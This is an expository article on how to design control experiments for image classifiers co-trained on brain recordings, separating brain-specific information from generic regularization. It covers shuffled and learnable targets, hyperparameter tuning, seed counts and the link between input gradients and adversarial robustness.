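# Control experiments for vision networks trained on brain recordings: brain data or generic regularization?

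## How is a vision network trained on brain recordings, and why might that make it robust?

Neural co-training trains an artificial neural network to perform a task and, at the same time, to match a brain's responses to images. Some papers call it "neural regularization". Since 2019, several groups have trained image classifiers this way, using recordings from the visual cortex of mice, macaques and humans, and have reported fewer errors on noisy or deliberately manipulated images. The reason for the improvement is less clear. The recordings may carry useful information about how animals see, or the network may benefit from almost any second training objective.

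### Image classifiers and their errors

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label from a fixed list. The classifiers in these experiments are convolutional neural networks, stacks of layers in which each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it. A layer's representation of an image is the set of numbers it produces for that image. Training changes the filter weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures error. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

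A classifier with high accuracy on ordinary test images can still fail on an image that looks unchanged to a person. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a network misclassify it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, write the computation as an optimization problem. Given an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the change τ that makes the loss ℓ of the network f as large as possible, while the size of τ stays within a budget ε:

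τ = argmax ℓ(f(x + τ), y), subject to ‖τ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The subscript p marks the measure of size. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 0.32. Changing one pixel by 0.32 gives the same L2 size but an L-infinity size 32 times as large. A network may therefore resist perturbations that are small by one measure but not those that are small by the other. Shao and colleagues show an L-infinity perturbation of 3/255, which is almost invisible, beside one of 30/255, which is easy to see.

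Researchers measure robustness in two ways. Some set a maximum perturbation size and count how many images the network still classifies correctly. Others search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label for each image and report the typical size. A larger size means a more robust network.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the network's weights and gradients. The standard example is projected gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings it back within the perturbation budget, and repeats. A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs. One kind starts from a different image that already gets a wrong label and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong. Comparing white-box and black-box attacks helps expose gradient masking,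 in which a network appears robust only because its gradients give the attacker no useful direction.

Common corruptions are ordinary image damage such as noise, blur or fog, not changes computed to fool a particular network. The usual benchmark, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, has 15 types of damage at five levels of severity. A network's performance on it may not match its performance under adversarial attack, and the co-training experiments do not all test the same kind of robustness. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani, Nix and colleagues, 2021) measured robustness to common corruptions, whereas *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) tested random noise and adversarial perturbations.

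### Recording from visual cortex

Object recognition in primates depends on the ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas that starts at primary visual cortex (V1) and runs to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Hubel and Wiesel found in 1959 that simple cells in V1 respond to edge-like patterns at particular places in the visual field. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) treats this work as the classic case of describing a neuron by its preferred stimulus. Neurons further along the stream respond to larger parts of the visual field. In IT, the activity of a population of neurons indicates an object's category even when its position, size or background varies.

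Two-photon imaging records many neurons at once. The neurons carry a fluorescent marker that brightens when they are active, and a scanning laser measures each cell's brightness. Li and colleagues used it to record about 8,000 units simultaneously in mouse V1. They chose mice because the genetic tools for recording on this scale are available in mice, but they concede that the mouse visual system is less sophisticated than the primate one.

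Electrodes detect the electrical impulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons directly, but they reach far fewer cells. A Utah array, a small grid of needles pushed into the cortex, records roughly 100 neurons at a time. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues, 2022) used monkey V1 data from such arrays, pooled from ten sessions with three anaesthetized animals. Safarani and colleagues used a 32-channel depth electrode to record 458 neurons from two awake macaques over 32 sessions. A third technique, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), works in humans without surgery, but it measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons.

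All of these signals are noisy. A neuron responds differently each time the same image is shown, and an experimenter who wants responses to thousands of images can show most of them only once or a few times. Li et al. and Safarani et al. therefore first fitted a predictive model, a network that estimates each neuron's response to an image, and then used its noise-free predictions in place of the recordings. So the classifier in these experiments learns to match the output of another artificial network, and the brain influences it only to the extent that the predictive model has captured the recordings.

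### The combined loss and its three forms

Co-training adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_task + α × L_brain

L_task is the classification loss, and L_brain measures how far the network's representation differs from the neural data. The regularization weight α sets how strongly L_brain counts, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. In Li and colleagues' procedure, each training step computes L_task on a batch of labeled images, then L_brain on a batch of image pairs from the animal experiment. Both terms change the same filters. The images shown to the animals need no labels and can come from a different collection than the classification images. After training, the classifier needs no neural data.

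Other papers use different formulas to balance the brain and task losses. Pirlot and colleagues use λ × L_brain + (1 − λ) × L_task, so λ is the brain term's share of the total weight. In their experiments, classification accuracy rose with λ at first and began to fall at 0.75. Safarani and colleagues learned the balance during training. Because the formulas differ, a weight of 20 in one paper is not comparable with a weight of 0.5 in another.

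The most direct form of L_brain is response prediction. A readout, usually a weighted sum of the features in an intermediate layer, predicts how strongly each recorded neuron responds to the image, and the loss is the average squared difference between prediction and target. Safarani and colleagues attached their readout to a layer that earlier work had found best for predicting V1, so the neural data shaped only the layers up to that one.

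A second form compares pairs of images rather than individual neurons. If two images evoke similar responses in the brain, they should evoke similar features in the network. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of responses. Suppose three neurons fire on average 4, 3 and 2 spikes per image. Image A evokes 5, 5 and 4 spikes, and image B evokes 6, 4 and 4. Subtracting the averages leaves (1, 2, 2) for A and (2, 1, 2) for B. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each list has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. An image C that evokes 6, 1 and 3 spikes leaves (2, −2, 1), and its similarity to A is (2 − 4 + 2) / 9 = 0. Without subtracting the averages, the similarities to A would be 0.99 for B and 0.85 for C, and most of the contrast between B and C would disappear.

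A similarity matrix collects these values for every pair of images, and L_brain penalizes the difference between the brain's matrix and the network's. For each pair, Li and colleagues apply arctanh to both values, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1, and then square the difference. If the network's similarity for images A and B were 0.5 where the neural value is 0.89, the penalty for that pair would be (0.55 − 1.42)², or about 0.76. *Training neural networks to mimic the brain improves object recognition performance* (Federer, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also matched similarity matrices, using recordings from monkey V1.

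Pirlot and colleagues introduced a third form, which maximizes the correlation between the two representations. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of the network's features and a weighted sum of the neural responses that correlate as strongly as possible across images. It then finds further pairs, each independent of the earlier ones. The "deep" version first passes each side through its own small network, so the relation between the two need not be linear. L_brain is the negative of the average correlation over ten pairs, so lowering the loss raises the correlation.

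Researchers disagree about which of these forms to use. Li and colleagues consider similarity matching the tighter constraint, since a readout can undo changes in the network. If training shrinks one feature tenfold, the readout can multiply it by ten, which leaves the predictions the same even though the similarities between images have changed. Pirlot and colleagues regard the tightness as a fault because matching similarity matrices forces a whole layer to resemble about a hundred neurons that cover only part of the visual field, and weights unreliable neurons as heavily as reliable ones. The objection about unreliable neurons applies to the method of Federer and colleagues but not to that of Li and colleagues, who scale each neuron by its signal-to-noise ratio. Both sides seem to be right on the main point, and either choice has a drawback. The more freedom a method has to transform the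 network's features before comparing them with the brain, the less a good match shows that the network has adopted the brain's way of organizing images.

### The neural co-training hypothesis and its rival

*Using human brain activity to guide machine learning* (Fong, Scheirer and Cox, 2018) describes a somewhat earlier way to guide a classifier with brain measurements. It used fMRI from one person who had viewed 1,386 photographs. A first classifier learned to tell from the voxels alone whether a photograph contained, say, an animal. Its confidence about each photograph became a weight c, which was used to train a second classifier on image features. If an error would normally incur a penalty of 0.8, the penalty for a photograph with c = 0.5 was 0.8 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.2. The second classifier became more accurate in all four categories tested, and improved more with hand-designed image features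 than with features from a neural network. These gains were in accuracy, not robustness. The method also differs from co-training because the brain data enter as a single number per image and never constrain a representation.

*Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* (Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues, 2019) gave the reason to expect robustness. Two learning systems trained on the same data can still differ on new kinds of input, because their architecture, learning rule and other design choices favor some solutions over others. The combined effect of these choices is called the system's inductive bias. Sinz and colleagues argue that artificial networks have rather unspecific biases and often rely on patterns peculiar to their training data, whereas brains constantly cope with drastic changes in sensory input. They suggest that neuroscience could supply constraints that bring networks closer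 to brains. Safarani and colleagues credit them with the neural co-training hypothesis, which holds that a network trained to classify images and predict neural responses together will inherit some of the brain's inductive bias and therefore generalize better to images unlike those it was trained on.

The animals in these experiments view undamaged images, so the hypothesis holds only if their responses to clean images contain enough information for the network to learn which features survive noise or blur. Li and colleagues make a more specific argument for adversarial perturbations. The perturbed image looks the same to an observer, so the neural responses to it are probably close to the responses to the original, and the change should also have little effect on a network with brain-like features. This argument is plausible for IT but weaker for V1, where neurons respond to local detail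 and two images that look alike may not evoke nearly the same activity.

Comparisons of already trained networks give the hypothesis only mixed support. According to *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), Hoak and colleagues examined 118 vision models and found that those more aligned with humans tend to resist L-infinity perturbations better, though the relation depends on how alignment is measured. Networks can also become robust through adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training set. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that nine networks trained this way diverged from the neural representation in macaque IT and in V4, an intermediate area. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026), by contrast, reports that adversarially robust versions of CLIP, a model trained to pair images with captions, improve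 the decoding of images from human fMRI. The two studies used different measures and species, so their results do not directly contradict each other. They suggest that a network can be robust without being especially brain-like, but neither tests whether adding brain data to training causes robustness.

The rival explanation is that adding a second loss may help whatever its target. Regularization is any addition to training that narrows the range of solutions a network can reach, and many regularizers improve performance on new data without containing any information about vision. A second loss competes with the classification loss for the same filters, which may keep the network from relying on fragile details of the training images. A target unrelated to the images could also add noise, which can itself make a network more robust. Shao and colleagues name both possibilities, as "generic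 regularization effects" and noise injection, but believe their controls exclude them. The co-trained network may also process extra images that the ordinary one does not.

A useful training target does not have to come from an animal. *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019), the later version of the paper by Federer and colleagues, describes monkey V1 as a "teacher", an idea that comes from earlier work in which small networks improved by matching the representations of larger artificial ones.

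Comparing a co-trained network with an ordinary one cannot separate the two explanations, because the co-trained network differs in two ways. It has an additional loss, and the target of that loss comes from a brain. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they did not know which aspects of the neural representation made their method work, and considered this the most important open question. They added that an answer might allow researchers to build the useful principle into networks directly, without large-scale recordings. Separating the explanations requires at least one more network, trained with the same kind of added loss but with a target that no longer carries what the neurons encode about each image. Testing that network shows how much of the robustness gain remains without that information.

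## What does each control experiment keep, and what does it remove?

A target made from brain recordings depends on the image, so a network can learn it and apply what it learned to new images. The target groups some images together and separates others, and its values have a particular mean, spread and set of correlations between neurons. Training on it also adds an extra loss, and often extra images. Each control uses a target that lacks some of these properties. No control removes only the information about each image, so what an experiment can show about brain data depends on which control it uses.

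In the table, a target counts as learnable if a network could predict it for images outside the training set.

| Control | Keeps | Removes | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole responses moved to other images | Every response pattern, the correlations between neurons, the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix | The link between image and pattern | No |
| Responses moved separately for each neuron | Each neuron's distribution of responses | The link to the image and the correlations between neurons | No |
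| Similarity entries shuffled | The set of similarity values | The link to the image and the consistency of the values with one another | No |
| Noise-matched numbers | The overall mean and spread | The link to the image, the correlations and the differences between neurons | No |
| Standard normal noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | The number of target values per image | Every statistic of the recordings | No |
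| Features of another trained network | A consistent dependence on image content | The brain as the source | Yes |
| Responses of an untrained network | A consistent dependence on the image, through random filters | The brain and all learning | Yes |
| Pixel similarities | Which images are alike pixel by pixel | Everything the cortex adds to the pixels | Yes |
| Matched spectrum | How variation divides among dimensions | Which images differ along which dimension | Yes; the network can choose its own features |
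| Robust artificial teacher (positive control) | Image-dependent targets from a network known to be robust | The brain as the source, wholly or in part | Yes |
| The same extra images, no brain target | Exposure to the images | The target itself | Nothing to learn |

### Shuffled responses and shuffled similarities

The word "shuffled" covers operations with quite different effects. Take four images that form two similar pairs. The responses to images 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do the responses to images 3 and 4, and every other pair has a similarity of 0:

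| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of such a matrix, here 1.9, 1.9, 0.1 and 0.1, describe how the responses divide among independent directions. The two large values come from what the images in each pair share, and the two small ones come from the differences within each pair.

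Suppose an experimenter swaps the image labels on the responses to images 2 and 3. The 0.9s move to the pairs (1,3) and (2,4), so the network must now treat images 1 and 3 as alike, whatever they show. The matrix still has two pairs of similar responses and the same eigenvalues (1.9, 1.9, 0.1 and 0.1), and some set of features could reproduce it exactly.

Shuffling the entries of the matrix moves each similarity value independently. The 0.9s might land on the pairs (1,2) and (1,3). The eigenvalues are then 1 + 1.27, 1, 1 and 1 − 1.27, where 1.27 is 0.9 times the square root of 2. The last is negative, which is impossible for the similarity matrix of any set of response patterns, in a brain or in a network. We can see why from the angles between patterns, since a similarity of 0.9 means an angle of about 26 degrees. If the patterns for images 2 and 3 each lie 26 degrees from the pattern for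 image 1, they are at most 52 degrees apart, so their similarity is at least 0.62. The shuffled matrix sets it to 0, so no network can match that target, even by memorizing it.

The problem gets worse with more images. Wigner's semicircle law gives the approximate range of a random matrix's eigenvalues when its entries are independent. The matrix of Li and colleagues covers 5,000 images. If the shuffled similarities had a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest eigenvalue would be around −13.

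Relabelling breaks the link between images and responses but keeps the geometry of the responses, whereas shuffling the entries of the similarity matrix destroys both. If a network trained on shuffled entries is less robust than a brain-trained one, the loss of geometry could be the reason, so the result would be little evidence about what the neurons encode. Li and colleagues describe the similarity matrix as "shuffled" in one place and random in another, without specifying the operation. They also suggest that the control can be seen as the similarity matrix of a poorly trained predictive model.

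Responses can be shuffled separately for each neuron or moved between images as whole patterns. *Improved object recognition using neural networks* describes a separate permutation for each neuron, which keeps every neuron's distribution of firing rates but breaks up the patterns across neurons. In the four-image example, with many neurons, all six similarities would move towards their average of 0.3, and the eigenvalues would become 1.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The similarity matrix would still be valid, but the two pairs would no longer stand out. Pirlot and colleagues shuffled the labels that link recordings to images and say that this preserves the recordings' latent structure, which suggests that they moved whole patterns. Safarani and colleagues shuffled responses "across images for all neurons", which could describe either method.

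Replacing the recordings with random numbers removes more of their structure. For the noise-matched control in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer and colleagues drew 39 numbers per image from a Gaussian distribution with the mean (0.495) and standard deviation (0.582) of the V1 data. All 39 come from the same distribution, so the differences between quiet and active neurons disappear. About a fifth of the numbers are negative, although firing rates can't be. Another control kept the standard deviation but raised the mean to 5.

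These similarities are cosines computed without subtracting the average response. For independent random numbers, such a cosine is close to the squared mean divided by the sum of the squared mean and the variance, which is about 0.42 for the noise-matched numbers and 0.99 for those with a mean of 5. The second target therefore requires the network to represent all images almost identically. If networks trained on it perform worse than those trained on the first, this extreme requirement may be the reason, rather than a lack of resemblance to V1.

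Training on a target that no features can satisfy can still help. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) sets the target for a pair of images to 1 if their pixel similarity exceeds 0.8, to −1 if it is below −0.8, and to 0 otherwise. If image 1 has a pixel similarity of 0.85 to both image 2 and image 3, but images 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, the targets are 1, 1 and 0, and no features can satisfy all three. The method still made the networks more robust to several attacks. A negative eigenvalue therefore shows that shuffled entries are a different kind of target from recorded similarities, but not whether training on shuffled entries helps.

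### Why a shuffled target is also an unlearnable one

Relabelling, noise-matched numbers and standard normal noise have one thing in common: the target is independent of what the image shows. Let t be the target for a neuron, with mean m, and let g(x) be a network's prediction from image x. If t and x are independent, the expected squared error is

E[(t − g(x))²] = Var(t) + E[(g(x) − m)²]

The cross term drops out because the average of t − m is zero for every image. The network cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when g(x) = m for every image, so the best general prediction is a constant. Suppose a neuron's shuffled responses are 2, 4, 6 and 8, equally often. Predicting 5 for every image gives an average squared error of 5. Predicting 4 for half the images and 6 for the other half, based on some visual feature, raises the expected error to 6.

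So a shuffled control both removes what the neurons encode and replaces a learnable target with one that the network cannot learn. The consequences depend on the form of the brain loss.

With response prediction, the readout can produce a constant by setting all its weights to zero and keeping only an offset. The error signal reaches the shared filters through those weights, so once they are zero, the brain loss no longer affects the classifier. The control is then little more than ordinary training, and it may score close to the baseline for that reason alone.

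Similarity matching has no readout that can adjust to the shuffled data, so the filters themselves have to change. The best general solution is to give every pair of images the same similarity. When the similarities use mean-subtracted responses, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, the average similarity is near zero, so the shuffled target pushes the network to represent all images as equally unrelated. This is itself a form of regularization and could plausibly affect robustness. Shuffling is therefore an active control under similarity matching but a nearly inactive one under a loss that uses a readout.

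The correlation method has a different problem, because random targets can give the network a training signal in every batch, although none of that signal carries over to the next. Pirlot and colleagues computed their loss on batches of 50 images, with ten dimensions on each side. At that size, two unrelated sets of numbers have a root-mean-square canonical correlation of about 0.45 by chance.

A network with enough capacity can also memorize the shuffled targets. If the shuffling is fixed before training, each image keeps the same wrong target throughout, and the network can learn the pairs one by one. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) gives an example from another field, in which a network learned to predict people's scores on a mental rotation test from brain scans. When the researchers permuted the scores, the training loss kept falling, but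 the loss on new people drifted towards chance.

Memorizing is easier with few images and many repetitions. Pirlot and colleagues used 956 images and repeated each one 20 times per epoch for 100 epochs, or about 2,000 times in total. Safarani and colleagues used 100,000 images with random crops, flips and rotations, which makes memorizing much harder. A network that memorizes arbitrary pairs uses part of its capacity to do so, which may hurt robustness for reasons unrelated to the brain. Pirlot and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their shuffled control, where mismatched recordings may have interfered with the features the classifier was learning.

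Measuring the brain loss on images held out from training would reveal much of this. If the loss falls on those images for the real target but not for the shuffled one, the two networks were solving different kinds of problem, and the comparison has to allow for that.

### Learnable targets from other sources

A stricter control replaces the recordings with responses that have no connection to a brain but still depend on the image in a regular way. The simplest source is an untrained network. Its weights are random, but it always gives the same response to the same image and generally gives similar responses to similar images. Another network can learn to predict these responses, including those to new images. If networks trained on brain recordings are more robust than networks trained on these responses, learnability cannot explain the difference, because both targets are learnable. The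 experimenter can also match the number of outputs, their means and their variances to those of the recorded neurons.

Li, Federer, Safarani, Pirlot and their colleagues do not report an untrained network as a control, which is a pity because it would take little compute. An untrained network would not be a neutral baseline, however, because it can share some structure with the brain. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compared networks with human brain responses and used randomly initialized ones as controls. One of these, a vision transformer, scored high on a set of synthetic images, apparently because its architecture suited them. If an untrained network matched one trained on brain data, the shared structure could still matter, but recordings would not be needed to obtain it.

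Li and colleagues also used a learnable control target, the similarities between images in one layer of VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. They chose the layer that earlier work had found most similar to V1, so the control keeps part of what makes V1 distinctive, which makes the test demanding. But the results are harder to interpret because VGG19 has the usual weaknesses of a standard classifier, and a network that imitates it may acquire those along with its useful features.

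Pixel similarities discard all learned features and keep only the pixel-by-pixel overlap between two images. They are a sensible choice for an early area such as V1. Attias and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between pixel similarities and those from the predictive model of mouse V1. A pixel control is therefore a narrower test than the shuffled control. It checks whether the recordings contribute anything that the images don't already supply.

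Another control matches the spectrum of neural activity, meaning the eigenvalues of the covariance between neurons. The nth largest eigenvalue is the variance along the nth most important dimension, and it falls off roughly as 1/n. Pirlot and colleagues describe how Nassar and colleagues (2020) trained networks to reproduce this spectrum. Relabelling the images also leaves the spectrum unchanged, as the four-image example suggests, but it imposes an arbitrary grouping of the images, which a spectrum target does not. If relabelled recordings fail to help while a matched spectrum succeeds, the spectrum may still be the useful ingredient, and the arbitrary grouping may have cancelled its benefit.

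Controls that remove something cannot reveal whether the training method works at all. For this an experiment needs a positive control, a target that ought to help. Safarani and colleagues built one in three steps:

1. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of clean and damaged images, with an extra loss that pulled together its responses to differently damaged versions of the same picture.
2. They fitted a readout from an intermediate layer of this robust network to the monkey recordings, and used it to generate responses to clean images.
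3. They co-trained a new network on those responses and on clean images only.

The new network never saw a damaged image, so any robustness it gained must have come through the training target. Safarani and colleagues treat its performance as a realistic upper bound for co-training on monkey data. If it had gained no robustness, a failure with monkey data would not have shown that the data were at fault, because the method might have been. However, the teacher's outputs passed through a readout fitted to V1, so the teacher is not wholly artificial and the comparison only partly separates a robust source from a biological one.

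The last row of the table concerns the extra images, which make up half of those that pass through the network during training in the method of Li and colleagues. An experimenter can test their effect by training on the same images with a different loss. Safarani and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by predicting neural responses to the classification images themselves. They also tried the recorded responses, which required a different and smaller set of images, and the gain was smaller. They attribute this to both the images and the noise in the recordings, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

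*Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026), a study of decoding images from brain activity, offers a cleaner example of control experiments. It investigates why synthetic fMRI helps a decoder reconstruct pictures from categories missing from its real training data. One control added the same kind of synthetic data for other categories. Another showed the decoder pictures from the missing category, but paired them with responses to different pictures. Neither control helped the decoder recognize the missing category better than a decoder trained without the additional data, although the data improved low-level measures such as pixel correlation. Co-training experiments could use similar controls to separate the effects of the number of images, exposure to particular images and correct responses.

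### The reproduced share

Studies measure robustness on different scales, so a common measure is useful for comparing their controls. The reproduced share is the part of the brain-trained network's gain that a control recovers:

reproduced share = (control − baseline) / (brain-trained − baseline)

Suppose an ordinary network classifies 30% of noisy images correctly, a brain-trained network 46%, and a control network trained with a shuffled target 42%. The control's share of the brain-trained network's gain is (42 − 30) / (46 − 30) = 0.75. The share is 0 if the control does no better than ordinary training, 1 if it does as well as the brain data, negative if it makes the network less robust than ordinary training does, and above 1 if it beats the brain data.

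The share depends on the attack and the perturbation size. For example, a control may recover most of the gain against random noise but little of it against adversarial perturbations. A share of 0.75 also doesn't mean that information about each image contributes the remaining 0.25. Two regularizers may produce the same gain through different mechanisms, and generic regularization might contribute less to a network trained on real recordings than to one trained on shuffled recordings.

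The measure also becomes unstable when the brain gain is small. If each of the three accuracies in the example has a standard error of 1 percentage point, the share of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08. If the brain gain were only 4 points and the control gain 3, the share would still be 0.75, but its standard error would be about 0.32. The result would then fit almost any control, from a weak one to one that outperforms the brain data.

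### Tuning, clean accuracy and seeds

The regularization weight can change the reproduced share considerably. A weight that suits one target may be too weak or too strong for another, because the losses differ in size and in how far training can reduce them. Pirlot and colleagues got the best accuracy at a weight of 0.5 with real data and 0.75 with shuffled data. Suppose the shuffled network in the invented example reaches 42% only at its own best weight, and 36% at the weight that suits the real recordings. Using the latter weight for both networks would halve the share, from 0.75 to 0.375, and make the brain data appear much more important than they are.

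Some studies give the controls less tuning than the real data. Li and colleagues report a range of weights only for the neural target, and robustness to noise rose as the weight increased. *Improved object recognition using neural networks* uses a weight ratio of 0.1 in its main comparison, the best ratio for real V1 data. An appendix repeats the comparison at 0.01 and 1.0 for every control. Testing three ratios is better than testing one, but ratios so far apart could easily miss a control's best one.

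Automatic balancing does not solve the problem, because it gives an unlearnable control less weight than the real data. The two networks then differ in the strength of regularization as well as in its content. Safarani and colleagues weight the neural loss by 1/(2σ²), where the network learns σ during training. For a fixed neural loss, the best σ² equals the loss. If the network can reduce the loss to 0.2 for real responses but only to 1.0 for shuffled ones, the real target gets five times the weight. Federer and colleagues adjusted their weight to keep the two losses in a constant ratio, which also gives less weight to a target whose loss stays high.

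The remedy is to try the same range of weights for every target, select each target's weight by the same rule on images reserved for that purpose, and report results for the full range. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), another decoding study, gives an example of this kind of reporting by comparing synthetic brain responses with a shuffled version at six amounts of real data and four amounts of synthetic data. Reporting only one favorable setting could have misled readers.

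The second thing to match is clean accuracy, the share of undamaged images that a network classifies correctly. A stronger added loss often makes a network more robust but less accurate, so networks trained on different targets are hard to compare if they are at different points on this trade-off. Safarani and colleagues reported clean accuracy of 49.3% for the ordinary network, 46.3% for the brain-trained one and 44.7% for the shuffled control. Lower clean accuracy also lowers a network's accuracy on damaged images. It lowers the typical size of the smallest successful perturbation too, because an image that the network already misclassifies needs no perturbation.

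Matching clean accuracy can also make a control look less successful. Suppose the shuffled network in the invented example has a clean accuracy of 80% at its best weight, while the brain-trained one has 88%. Reducing the weight until the control also reaches 88% might lower its accuracy on noisy images from 42% to 38%, and the share would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Part of the control's apparent success would have come from giving up clean accuracy. Attias and colleagues accept any setting that keeps clean accuracy at 90% or more of the ordinary network's. This excludes useless networks but still allows clean accuracy to differ between the networks being compared. If the ordinary network scores 90%, one regularized network could score 90% and another 81%. Plotting robustness against clean accuracy for every weight avoids having to choose a single point.

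Finally, two networks with the same design and data differ in performance because training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. The number that fixes these random choices is the seed. To detect a difference d between two groups of networks with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the number of seeds per group is roughly

n = 7.84 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. For example, the clean accuracies of the brain-trained and shuffled networks in Safarani and colleagues' study differ by 1.58 percentage points, with standard deviations of 1.30 and 0.61. The formula gives 7.84 × (1.69 + 0.37) / 2.50, or about 6.5, so the comparison needs seven seeds, or eight to allow for error in the estimated standard deviations. The study used five, which gives less than an 80% chance of detecting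 even this difference. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 26 seeds.

Comparing brain data with a good control takes many more seeds than comparing it with no regularization. When the reproduced share is 0.75, the gap between the brain-trained network and the control is a quarter of the total gain. Because the required number of seeds is inversely proportional to d², detecting that gap takes 16 times as many seeds as detecting the gain. Most co-training studies use five to ten seeds, which is enough to detect a large effect but too few to rule out a small advantage of brain data over a control. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026), which applies neural targets to simulated reaching movements, used 100 seeds and chose its regularization strengths on the training data alone. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* used only four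 initialization seeds for its untrained networks but reports their standard deviation as a fraction of the gap under study. If that fraction is 1 in both groups, the formula gives about 16 seeds per group.

In some papers, error bars show the standard deviation across seeds. In others, they show the standard error of the mean, which is less than half as long with five seeds. Repeating training with different seeds also measures only one source of variation. The result of a shuffled control depends on the particular shuffle, so each seed should use a new one. The recordings come from a few animals, and more training runs can't show whether another animal's neurons would have produced the same gain.

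## How much robustness can any added training loss produce?

A shuffled target contains no information about individual images, so if training on one makes a classifier more robust, the added loss itself must be the cause. For small adversarial perturbations, a simple explanation is that the added loss may reduce how steeply the classification loss rises as the pixels change.

### The input gradient

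The input gradient g has one entry per pixel, the rate at which the classification loss changes with that pixel. A small perturbation τ changes the loss by about g₁τ₁ + g₂τ₂ + …, summed over all pixels. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. Pixel i raises the loss most when τᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and size ε, and it then adds ε|gᵢ|. The largest possible rise is therefore

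Δℓ ≈ ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. If three pixels have gradients of 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the best perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), and the loss rises by 0.035. For an L2 budget, the same argument gives ε times the L2 norm of g.

Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel, so a network can be quite safe from noise and still easy to attack. Take a grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels in which every gradient entry has a size of 0.05. The gradient's L1 norm is 51.2, so an attack with ε = 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.51, enough to lower the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.54. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the loss typically changes by only 0.016.

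The same ε is also a much harder test on large images. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved that, for most standard architectures, the L1 norm of the loss gradient at the start of training grows with the square root of the number of input values. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 147 times as many values as the small grayscale image, so the norm would be about 12 times as large.

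The formula is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked it on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 color photographs. They trained the networks in several ways and attacked them with perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range. Vulnerability followed the average gradient norm almost exactly, whichever training method was used. Penalizing the L1 norm gave nearly the same results as penalizing the L2 norm.

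A classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, and chooses the label with the highest one. If z is the gap between the correct label's logit and its closest rival's, the smallest ε that closes the gap is approximately z / ‖∇z‖₁, where ∇z is the gradient of the gap. To improve robustness, an added loss must therefore reduce the gradient relative to the gap. For example, with a gap of 4 and a gradient norm of 400, ε is 0.01. Halving all the logits halves both numbers, so ε stays at 0.01 and the network's decisions don't change.

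Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that continuing to train a network after its training loss had stopped falling could improve test accuracy but severely damaged robustness. An added loss may therefore help simply by slowing the classification training, which would leave the network less accurate but more robust, like an ordinary network whose training was stopped early. A co-training study could test this by including an ordinary network whose training is stopped when it reaches the brain-trained network's clean accuracy.

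### Gradient penalties, noise and smoothed labels

The most direct regularizer adds the size of the input gradient to the loss. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the idea in 1992 as "double backpropagation", according to *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which uses the form

L = ℓ + λ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂²

where ∇ₓℓ is the input gradient and λ the regularization weight. The penalty needs no second dataset and no attacked images. It is nevertheless close to adversarial training: Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, for small ε, training on equal parts clean and attacked images amounts to penalizing the gradient norm with weight ε/2.

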